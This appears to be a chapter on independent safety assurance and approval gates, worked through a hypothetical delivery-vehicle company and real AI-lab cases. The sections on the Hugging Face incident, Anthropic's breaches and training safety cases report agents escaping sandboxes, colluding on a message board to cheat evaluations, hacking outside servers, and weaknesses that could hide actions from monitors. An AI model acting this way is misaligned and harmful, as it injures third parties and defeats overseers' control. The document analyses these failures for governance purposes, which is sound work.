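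The workshop report has limits as evidence. It groups the answers by theme to keep the bodies anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether all six wanted an early safety case or only one or two. It records opinions and does not compare projects that started early with projects that started late. Topcu and colleagues also warn that a lack of assurance leads to longer development, higher costs and more patches after delivery, but they give no measurements.

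Driverless-vehicle companies have tried to build this coordination into their safety management systems. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report for Adapting a Safety Management System* (2021) adapted a framework from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power for companies that test driverless vehicles. Wichner and colleagues consider the four-part aviation model too narrow for a business that combines car making, AI software and transport services. They compared about 1,700 headings from existing frameworks and proposed five elements: safety culture, planning, governance, risk management and safety management throughout the product's life.

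Three of their proposals concern how the two teams work together. Safety committees would include experts who are independent of engineering, product development and operations. Project managers would map which tasks depend on safety work, so that the safety work starts earlier. "Interface management" would give the company a standing procedure for managing how departments' goals, incentives and tasks interact. At the delivery company, for instance, someone would have to notice that the engineering team earns a bonus for finishing in week 42 while the assurance team needs complete evidence by then.

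The proposal is voluntary, its lead author works at Waymo, and the paper reports no results from a company that has used it. Other work depends on such practices. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro et al., 2026) proposes criteria for judging whether a driverless vehicle is ready, and states that a company needs appropriate safety management practices to apply them.

### Two hazard lists, then one log

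The engineering and assurance teams should each write their own list of hazards before analysing them together, so that the assurance team does not adopt the engineers' blind spots.

Separate lists also give a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose that the engineers list 60 hazards, the assurance team lists 40, and 30 appear on both lists. The engineers found 30 of the assurance team's 40, or 75%. If they found 75% of all hazards, the total is:

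60 ÷ 0.75 = 80

Suppose one team lists 60 hazards and another lists 40, with 30 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 40 are probably about half of the total, which would be 80. The combined list has 60 + 40 − 30 = 70 hazards, so about 10 are probably missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the two teams search independently, but colleagues usually share some blind spots, so the true number missing is probably higher than 10.

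The merged list becomes the hazard log. The company should keep only one, because two logs soon differ on which hazards are still open. Anyone, including a depot supervisor, may add an entry, but nobody may delete one. An engineer owns each entry and records the proposed fix. Only an assessor may record that the fix works, and the technical authority may lower a severity rating only with the assessor's agreement. If the engineers considered an entry a matter of customer convenience, as General Motors did with its ignition switch, it would then stay in the log until somebody outside the product team had looked at it.

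### Handing over evidence as it appears

Engineers should give the assessor every result, including failures, in the week they produce it. The assessor also needs to see the underlying data and talk to the people who collected it. For example, a slide might show that the detector finds 98% of pedestrians, while the raw results show that most of those it misses are children. For the AI agent that repairs software, the assessor needs the record of every command the agent ran, not just a list of successful repairs.

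Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe what such access would involve at an AI laboratory. Auditors would receive the same kind of introduction as new technical staff and get alerts before releases. They could see the code, the development plans and the use of computing power. Working this closely for months can make auditors reluctant to criticise people they like, so they would also rotate between teams.

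### Review capacity

A steady supply of evidence helps only if somebody has time to read it, and AI tools now let engineers produce work much faster. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a business software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests (batches of code changes to be reviewed before they join the product) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

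AI probably caused only part of that increase. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for company-wide changes, is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. That figure is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

The effect on reviewers is easier to see. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human review became both rarer and thinner:

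| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, about 11 had no human review. For every 310 afterwards, about 99 had none, which is nine times as many. Reviewers could not keep up, even though the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65.

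He and colleagues did not measure defects, incidents or how easy the code was to maintain, but they did check two rough signs of trouble. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would not reveal a rare and serious fault. The study also covers ordinary code review at one company with a generous budget for AI tools, so it cannot show what would happen to safety assurance. Its most relevant finding is that the company coped with the backlog by letting more pull requests skip human review, while those that received a written human comment still took longer than before the surge.

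Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues found that regular contributors submitted more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024, with a median increase of 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with signs of AI use and 46% for other code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, and wordier code would lower the rate even if reviewers commented just as much. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, so a company that tracked only whether reviews happened would have missed the decline.

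The delivery company can work out its own limit in advance. Suppose that engineers produce 10 pieces of safety evidence a week, each takes three hours to review, and the assessor has 30 hours a week. The assessor can just keep up. If output rises 2.09-fold, review would take 62.7 hours a week and the backlog would grow by 32.7 hours a week. After ten weeks, clearing the backlog would take the assessor almost 11 weeks, even if the engineers produced nothing more.

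The safety plan should therefore limit the review backlog as well as set the review time. For example, once the assessor is two weeks behind, engineers could stop changing safety-critical functions until the backlog shrinks, or the company could pay for more reviewers. AI tools can do some of the checking, but if a company counts automated checks as human ones, it will not notice when people stop doing checks themselves.

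Bodkin and colleagues propose random audits to check whether people still understand the work they approve, though no laboratory has yet tried this. Auditors would choose a piece of work at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Sampling can therefore reveal that understanding has declined across a company, but it is a poor way to find one dangerous change.

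### The boundary between advising and assessing

In week 16, before any test on a public street, the assessor runs a trial on a closed track. A child-sized dummy moves out from behind a parked van, and its head comes into view when the delivery vehicle is 14 metres away. The detector does not recognise it as a person until the whole body is clear of the van, when the vehicle is only 8 metres away. The vehicle is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, or 8.3 metres per second. It needs half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second, so it stops after:

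(8.3 × 0.5) + 8.3² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 10 metres

The vehicle hits the dummy. The assessor enters the hazard in the log, and the engineer who leads work on the detector becomes the hazard's owner. He asks the assessor what speed she would accept. She has already calculated that at 20 kilometres an hour the vehicle would stop in 5.4 metres.

An independent safety assessor should not tell the engineer what speed the vehicle should use. If she chooses the speed, she will later be testing her own idea. She will be less inclined to ask whether it still works on a wet road, and she will be embarrassed if it doesn't.

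An independent safety assessor can help developers by explaining what a requirement means, describing exactly how the vehicle failed, and saying what kind of evidence would persuade her. For example, she can tell them that the vehicle must stop in all permitted weather and that their results cover only dry roads. But if she tells them to make the vehicle slow down beside parked vans, she is designing a fix, and whoever designs a fix cannot assess it, whichever team they belong to.

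The boundary between assessment and advice is hard to keep because advice can be indirect. "Have you thought about the speed?" is a suggestion phrased as a question. An assessor can also make a design decision just by rejecting proposals. If she rejects 30, 27 and 24 kilometres an hour without giving reasons and then accepts 20, she has chosen the speed. Acceptance criteria that describe the required outcome make this less likely, because she can point to the criterion the vehicle failed to meet.

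A strict boundary can also slow development. In a company of 40 people, the assessor may know more than anyone else about braking near parked vehicles, and the engineers could lose weeks looking for an answer she already has. The company can let her advise if she then withdraws from assessing that hazard and the outside assessor takes over. Bodkin and colleagues similarly require auditors to withdraw if they had a meaningful role in the work or supervised it. They expect this to happen more often with internal auditors, who may previously have worked in research and development.

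The log should record each withdrawal. An assessor usually becomes a co-designer through many small favours that each save an afternoon, so she and the engineers may not notice it happening. If the log shows that she has advised on 12 of 40 hazards, the company needs another assessor for those 12 and should ask why the engineers rely on her so much.

### From the first fix to closure

In response, the engineers retrain the detector on images of partly hidden children and limit the vehicle to 20 kilometres an hour beside parked vehicles. In their own daylight trials, the detector now recognises the dummy at 12 metres, and the vehicle stops with plenty of room.

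*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how to check a learned component. The developers train the model on one set of data and keep a separate set for verification. Independent testers then look for the limits of its performance before deployment. If the model fails, the developers collect more data or redefine the component's requirements.

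The assessor therefore repeats the trial in conditions she chooses herself, including a wet road at dusk. The detector recognises the dummy from only 6 metres away. On the wet road the vehicle slows by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 6.6 metres to stop and hits the dummy again. Dusk is within the company's operating conditions, but the training images barely covered it. Hodge and colleagues use a similar example, in which engineers train a vision model on daytime images and then deploy it at night.

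She tells the engineers which conditions caused the failure but doesn't give them her recordings. If they trained the detector on those recordings, a later pass might show only that it had learned that particular set. The engineers collect their own images at dusk and lower the speed limit to 15 kilometres an hour in rain or poor light, which shortens the wet stopping distance to 4.3 metres.

| Week | Who acts | What they do | Status in the log |
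|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Assessor | Finds the hazard and records the failed trial | Open |
| 16 | Technical authority | Confirms that the hazard could kill | Open |
| 17–19 | Detector lead, as owner | Retrains the detector and limits the speed | Fix proposed |
| 20 | Assessor | Repeats the trial on a wet road at dusk, and the vehicle fails | Reopened |
| 21–23 | Detector lead | Adds images taken at dusk and lowers the speed limit again | Fix proposed |
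| 24 | Assessor | Runs 60 new trials without a collision | Fix verified |
| 25 | Technical authority and outside assessor | Review the evidence and sign | Closed |

The safety plan had required 60 trials without a collision. A vehicle that hit the dummy 5% of the time would still pass by luck in about 1 attempt in 20, because 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. If the engineers made three "fixes" that changed nothing and fully retested the vehicle after each, the chance of at least one lucky pass would rise to 1 − (1 − 0.046)³, or about 13%. The log therefore has to show the failed attempts as well as the final pass, and the reviewers in week 25 should ask why the last fix worked. Here there is a physical explanation, because the vehicle's stopping distance is now shorter than the distance at which it detects the dummy.

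The closed entry must state the residual risk, which is that the vehicle still cannot stop in time for a child who first appears 3 metres ahead. It should also list what would reopen the hazard, such as retraining the detector, moving a camera or raising the speed limit.

### A procedure for dissent

Suppose the project manager wants to start street trials in week 21, while the hazard is still open. He reasonably argues that a safety operator will be on board and the trials will produce useful data. The assessor replies that Uber also had an operator on board in Tempe. If they settle this in a meeting, the manager may promise to "keep the speed down near parked cars". Two weeks later, an operator who was not at the meeting drives past a row of vans at 30 km/h. Nobody can establish what the promise covered or whether anyone was supposed to pass it on.

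A written procedure avoids this and need not be long:

1. The objector names the hazard, the evidence and the activity that should wait.
2. The person responsible for the decision answers in writing within five working days, and the answer must address the hazard.
3. If the objector is not satisfied, the dispute goes to the technical authority and then to a board member who is not responsible for the schedule.
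4. The board member decides within another five working days and signs the decision, and the log keeps every document.

The activity should wait until the procedure ends. Otherwise the manager could win by answering slowly, because the trials would be over before the deadline. Bodkin and colleagues use the same principle in their proposed audits, where restrictions stay in force during an appeal and work goes on hold if the audit meeting is not held in time.

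A rule that pauses work when someone objects could be abused to delay a project, so the pause should cover only the activity named in the objection. Engineers also need protection from an assessor who is wrong. In Bodkin and colleagues' procedure, engineers see a draft of the findings and can request corrections before publication. They can then appeal to a review board, which may appoint a second audit team but should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that nobody benefits from studying after it.

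Protecting people who object is the hardest part. Anonymity is unrealistic in a company of 40, where everyone can guess who was worried about the vans. The board should therefore decide an objector's pay and any dismissal, and check a year later whether people who objected have fared worse than their colleagues. But the board cannot stop a manager from leaving someone out of interesting work.

The procedure should be open to everyone at the company. Wichner and colleagues point out that front-line workers notice abnormal conditions that do not show up in the data, and cite NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model. An operator who has seen children playing between parked vans on the planned route may know more about this hazard than either team.

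In this case, the project manager might answer that the trials will start in week 21, but only on streets where parking is illegal, until the technical authority and the outside assessor close the hazard. The assessor can accept that, and the restriction then goes into the written instructions for every operator, including those who missed the meeting.

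## Approvals before testing, training and internal use

The delivery company's project manager wanted to start street trials in week 21, about seven months before the launch. An unfinished vehicle can injure a cyclist as badly as a released one, so the trial needs its own approval. The table lists five milestones at which a company should have to ask for permission.

| Milestone | Evidence due | Assessor's product | Who decides | After a refusal |
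|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project start | Intended use, two hazard lists, safety plan | Review of the hazards and the plan | Board | Engineers change the concept before they build anything |
| First test or training run that can affect the outside world | Results from simulation or a closed site, and a plan for running the test safely | Written opinion on the test | Technical authority | Testing stays in simulation or on the closed site |
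| Internal use | Test results, named users, tools and permissions, monitoring | Written opinion with restrictions | Technical authority | Staff keep the old version, and the new one stays in testing |
| Limited release | Complete safety case, with every serious hazard closed | Full assessment | Chief executive, who needs the technical authority's agreement | The date moves or the operating conditions shrink |
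| Expansion or major change | Results so far and an analysis of what changes | Assessment of the change | The same two people | The current version and fleet size stay as they are |

No single standard contains this whole sequence. The early start comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, the independent reviews of hazards and changes come from ISO 26262, and the need for a technical authority's agreement comes from NASA and SUBSAFE. The second milestone is modelled on California's road-test permits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three developers' policies, found that the developers typically plan evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

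A refusal leaves the system at the last milestone it passed. That makes it easier for a technical authority to refuse, because the engineers can keep working and come back with better evidence.

### What reviewers check before a test

Before the first test that could affect outsiders, the assessor should examine the limits on the test, the people supervising it, the means of stopping it, the third parties at risk and the plan for reporting incidents.

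The limits for the delivery company's street trial are a list of streets, a top speed and the permitted hours. The limits for the AI agent that repairs software are the servers, accounts and websites it can reach. The assessor should try to break these limits herself, because someone may have entered a setting wrongly even if the written plan is sound. She might give the vehicle a destination outside the permitted streets and check whether it drives there.

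Some tests require the company to switch safeguards off. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model *could* attack a computer network learns little if a filter blocks every attempt. For each safeguard the company plans to switch off, the reviewer should ask whether the test requires its removal and what will provide the same protection during the test. A monitor that only watches and alerts people may be able to stay on, because it doesn't block the model's actions.

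A human supervisor may add little safety when nobody checks on the supervisor, as Uber's single operator in Tempe shows. AI agents can also be too numerous for one person to follow. Spending one minute reading the work of each of 1,200 agents would take 20 hours. People can supervise a test on that scale only with automated monitors that pick out what they should read.

The stop mechanism must work faster than the system can do harm. At 30 kilometres an hour, the delivery vehicle covers 8.3 metres every second. If an operator on board takes 1.5 seconds to hit the brakes, the vehicle travels about 12 metres before it begins to slow. A remote operator with a delayed video picture might take 3 seconds, by which time the vehicle has travelled 25 metres. A remote stop button may therefore satisfy a checklist but act too late to prevent the harm.

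People on the street have not agreed to take part in a vehicle trial. The company should tell the city and the emergency services where its vehicles will be, and carry enough insurance to compensate anyone it injures. In a test of AI agents, an agent might reach the systems of outside businesses. These businesses usually don't know the test exists, so the laboratory needs a way to contact them quickly.

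The reporting plan should state who is told about an incident and how soon, who preserves the records, who may restart the test, and what that person must know first. Without that last requirement, engineers can repair the fault they have found and resume within hours, before anyone understands why the system exploited it.

### Permits for road tests

In California, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), as well as from its own reviewers, to test driverless vehicles on public roads. The rules in force since 2018, which the DMV began to revise in 2025, distinguish testing with a safety driver from testing without one.

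For the first permit, the company must show that it has tested the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble its intended surroundings, and that it can pay at least $5 million in damages. It must train its safety drivers, who sit at the controls and must be ready to take over. Once testing starts, the company must report within 10 days any collision that causes injury or property damage. It must also report each year how often its drivers had to take over or the system gave up control.

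The second permit requires other protections in place of a person at the controls. The vehicle must have a communication link to a remote operator trained by the company. The company must notify local authorities in the areas where it will test, and give the police and fire services a plan that explains, among other things, how to reach the operator and move a stranded vehicle. It must also certify that the vehicle can drive within its operating conditions without a human.

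Much of this evidence consists of the company's own statements. The DMV reviews the application and can refuse it, but does not give each vehicle a driving test. The revision proposed in 2025 would add a minimum distance for the DMV to check, requiring ordinary driverless vehicles to cover 50,000 test miles at one stage before moving to the next. That would expose frequent faults but could reveal little about rare ones, since Cruise had driven a hundred times as far before what it counted as its first pedestrian injury.

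The two-permit design proved useful when the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it went back one stage instead of losing all access to the road. The scheme is less effective when a company can move its testing to another state. Uber began testing in San Francisco in December 2016 without a permit, and the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 of its vehicles. Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require a permit, and one of its vehicles later killed Elaine Herzberg there.

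An AI laboratory in California needs no comparable permit to test an agent. The approval behind the next case was therefore OpenAI's alone.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of some of its servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI runs such evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, but the model mostly responsible for the break-in was a research model it never intended to release.

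According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside investigators, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the evaluation. The attack grew out of that effort, and about 700 agents joined it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested the isolated environment and limited its access to the outside world. It had also run the models without the safeguards it gives customers, to measure their full abilities. The account does not name anyone who approved running the models without those safeguards in that environment, or who weighed the risk to outside companies.

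OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), but it did not run them on these evaluations. Running them would not have reduced the abilities being measured. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

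The second gap was in the tasks. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 problems, and some of these may have had no known solution. They made up 22% of the set but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that agents rarely gave up, and that some turned to riskier methods as they kept trying. A reviewer could have asked beforehand what an agent was supposed to do when it got stuck, and whether the scoring gave it any reason to stop.

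The third thing missing was a clear rule for responding to a warning. OpenAI's technical report on the incident contains enough detail to build a fairly complete timeline of what people noticed and decided.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know of the board or grasp its importance |
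| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Investigators found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | No new warning | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
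| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |

The break-in began on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff advised letting the run continue. They knew about the message board by then, but the people who led the response on 5 July did not understand what it meant. This is an example of the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe.

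The restart was probably the most avoidable mistake. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about but had not established why agents kept looking for new ones, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report concluded that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's wording is milder. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

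Hugging Face, the injured third party, noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the test. OpenAI also needed several attempts to shut down all work with the family of models responsible. Staff reported by 23 July that they had done so, but on 29 July they found another copy in use. The approval for a test should therefore include an inventory of every version running, because a company can't halt versions it has not listed.

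METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, published a separate investigation that adds much more independent evidence about the agents than about staff. OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes the published report as covering activity from 26 June, but even this longer period excludes the warning in late May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also sets out to explain how the models behaved, not why staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI is still reviewing that question itself.

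The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its computing credit. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they noted. The investigation's narrow scope probably limited the findings more than any redaction did.

### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the evaluations, some of which dated back to April. One of the models had published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

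An assessor can find a misconfiguration by testing the system's limits directly instead of reading about them. The misconfiguration also makes it harder to attribute the Hugging Face incident to something peculiar to OpenAI. The two cases differ, however, because OpenAI's agents defeated barriers that the company had put in place.

### What the laboratories paused and restarted

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its first pause with the riskiest research work, stopping its most capable models from running in research clusters on work that could execute code or reach the internet. The company reviewed each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest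 models meant for release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The pause therefore does not show how OpenAI would respond to an incident alone. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account of the incident on 26 August.

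The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training reached the internet through another configuration error. The response was much quicker this time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert came 15 minutes after the breach and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred, after teams of its own agents had tried to break out and staff had fixed the flaws the agents found.

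The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October the two groups had not verified the repairs.

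Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but the company said this decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

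The companies imposed these costly pauses on themselves, but only after the harm had occurred. On 27 June, OpenAI staff needed a reason to stop the activity when a warning arrived. OpenAI has since changed how staff should respond. The monitoring system is meant to alert people within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

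Intervening within an hour would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours to get from their test environment into Hugging Face, but it would be far too slow for an agent that can delete a database with one command. For actions like this, approval has to depend on what the agent is unable to do, because nobody will have time to intervene.

### Approval for internal use

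A company often starts using an AI system itself before customers can. The system then does real work with real permissions, although internal use is easy to mistake for more testing. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's safety policy, employees there can give an internal model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. This largely removes the isolation that protected everyone during research, so OpenAI expects to rely more on the model's own behaviour, restrictions built into the surrounding software, and live monitoring.

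The delivery company faces a smaller version of the same decision if it has built the software-repair agent for sale and wants its own engineers to use it first. The application for approval should name the 12 engineers who will have access, the servers the agent can change and the commands it can't run. It should also include test results for those permissions and the name of someone who can withdraw access at night. Without these details, "internal use" might mean 12 people at first and everyone in the company later. Outside reviewers found much the same ambiguity in Google DeepMind's safety case.

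Employees also supervise the agent differently from testers, whose job is to watch it. An engineer with a broken server wants it repaired and will be tempted to approve whatever the agent proposes. The assessor should therefore count how often employees reject a proposal during the first weeks, because their approval is a weak safeguard if they almost never do.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the evaluations before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company built new tests and a monitor that can pause a session, then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then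 restored limited access.

The withdrawal shows that approval at the third milestone can be reversed. The replay gave the company some evidence for its decision, but safeguards built after a set of failures ought to catch those same failures. The delivery company's assessor avoided this weakness by keeping her recordings from the engineers. Access should return in small steps because a replay cannot reveal new kinds of failure.

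OpenAI introduced a compulsory evaluation of Astra's behaviour before wider internal use of the model. Since November, its policy has required a safety review before any model moves from research to internal deployment. The policy is less definite about who does the reviewing, saying only that the Safety Advisory Group *may* review the company's determinations and that the board's safety committee may oversee them. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers internal deployment only "in some cases". If a rule leaves it open whether the more independent body reviews a case, a manager in a hurry could skip that review.

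### Safety cases for training runs

The Hugging Face agents learned some of their behavior during training. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of these attempts. An approval process that starts at evaluation is therefore too late to prevent the behavior that models learn in training.

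In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Two years before the incident, Buhl and colleagues had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, not just to deploy. This goes beyond the usual meaning of "safety case", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties to deployment. During training, the system changes with every update, so the people who approve a run are judging a model that does not exist yet. Their approval must therefore be conditional on measurements taken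 during the run.

OpenAI wants each case to cover three technical safeguards, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out:

- **Alignment training**, which should make the model behave as its developers intend. People and AI agents look for tasks that reward cheating and repair them. The developer also tracks how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and sets a level at which the run must stop.
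- **Containment**, which means isolated environments that the developer repeatedly attacks with versions of the model in training. Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring**, which should catch misaligned actions while the run is under way and pause the run automatically if necessary.

The automated graders that reward the model should not see its chain of thought. If the graders penalised incriminating thoughts, the model might learn to leave them out, and the monitors that read its chain of thought would catch less misbehaviour.

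OpenAI's process for judging the case is stronger than the one it used before. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, describes a "dissent report" in which someone looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff later discover something that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, they should activate a plan to pause every run that depends on the case.

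Any reviewer can veto the run, and it can't start until all of them agree, so a reviewer's silence holds it back, as in the Navy and at NASA. But these reviewers are less independent than those in the Navy and at NASA. The head of research is responsible for both the training run and judging it, and all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI tries to counter this by making research leaders answer for the safety case and any incident in their performance reviews. That could encourage careful work, but it could also discourage a leader from classifying something as an incident.

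It is also unclear from the published description whether someone from another team has to write the dissent report. This matters a lot because a colleague who helped design the run would miss most of the same problems as the rest of the team. The board's safety committee can see the case, and auditors are to have enough access to check it, but neither has to approve it before the run starts. The outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November have no veto either.

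The guidelines also have gaps. They apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment, which the separate November policy covered. They call for a level at which the run must stop but don't set a number that other developers could adopt. The recommended measures also don't specify how much residual risk OpenAI considers acceptable during training.

OpenAI has since built part of the approval process into its computer systems. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, describes a central service that must give permission before a model can produce output for a research task. Any task in which the model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If the service itself fails, frontier research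 models stop until it recovers. This is an improvement on searching for stray copies over several days. The service can check that an approval exists, but people still have to judge whether the justification is sound.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought the guidelines might not be enough but would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried them out. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which might eventually supply the missing thresholds.

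By 1 December, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Companies would share limits on how capable models may become and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. For the first limit, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

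The proposed measure combines perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. OpenAI has published its own figures, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot check them. A company could therefore be the only one able to tell when its model has reached the point where the company must ask for permission.

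## Examining the safety evidence before release

Before the limited release, the delivery company has to give its assessor a complete safety case. The people who wrote it have spent a year convincing themselves of its conclusion. If the assessor reads it from start to finish, checking each statement for errors, she will probably be convinced too, because most of the statements will be true. The serious problems are more likely to be in what the writers left out or in how they connected the statements.

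The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson. Each read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, these notes together contained many of the problems that the group later worked out in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance found problems more easily. A company can therefore learn a lot by having competent people spend a few days reading its safety case separately.

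There is no settled method for the rest of the examination. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, assessed safety cases from several developers but still considers systematic ways of evaluating them underdeveloped. His method compares a company's argument with safety cases that others have already reviewed. The comparison should quickly expose any part missing from the company's argument, unless the reviewed cases lack it too.

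### Taking a safety case apart

The engineers' first version of the top claim is "The vehicles are safe." Nobody could test that, so the assessor sends it back until it is specific enough to be false:

*One hundred vehicles running software version 4.2 will cause fewer than one injury collision per million miles while delivering parcels on the approved streets, at the approved speeds, between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., in any weather except snow.*

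Google DeepMind's reviewers could not send the safety case back to its developer. It ruled out "severe harm" without defining the term, so they had to adopt their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A developer could object that it had meant something different by the term.

The assessor then traces each subclaim to its evidence.

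| Subclaim | Evidence from the company | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects people in time to stop | Track trials with dummies | No trial included a wheelchair or a pram |
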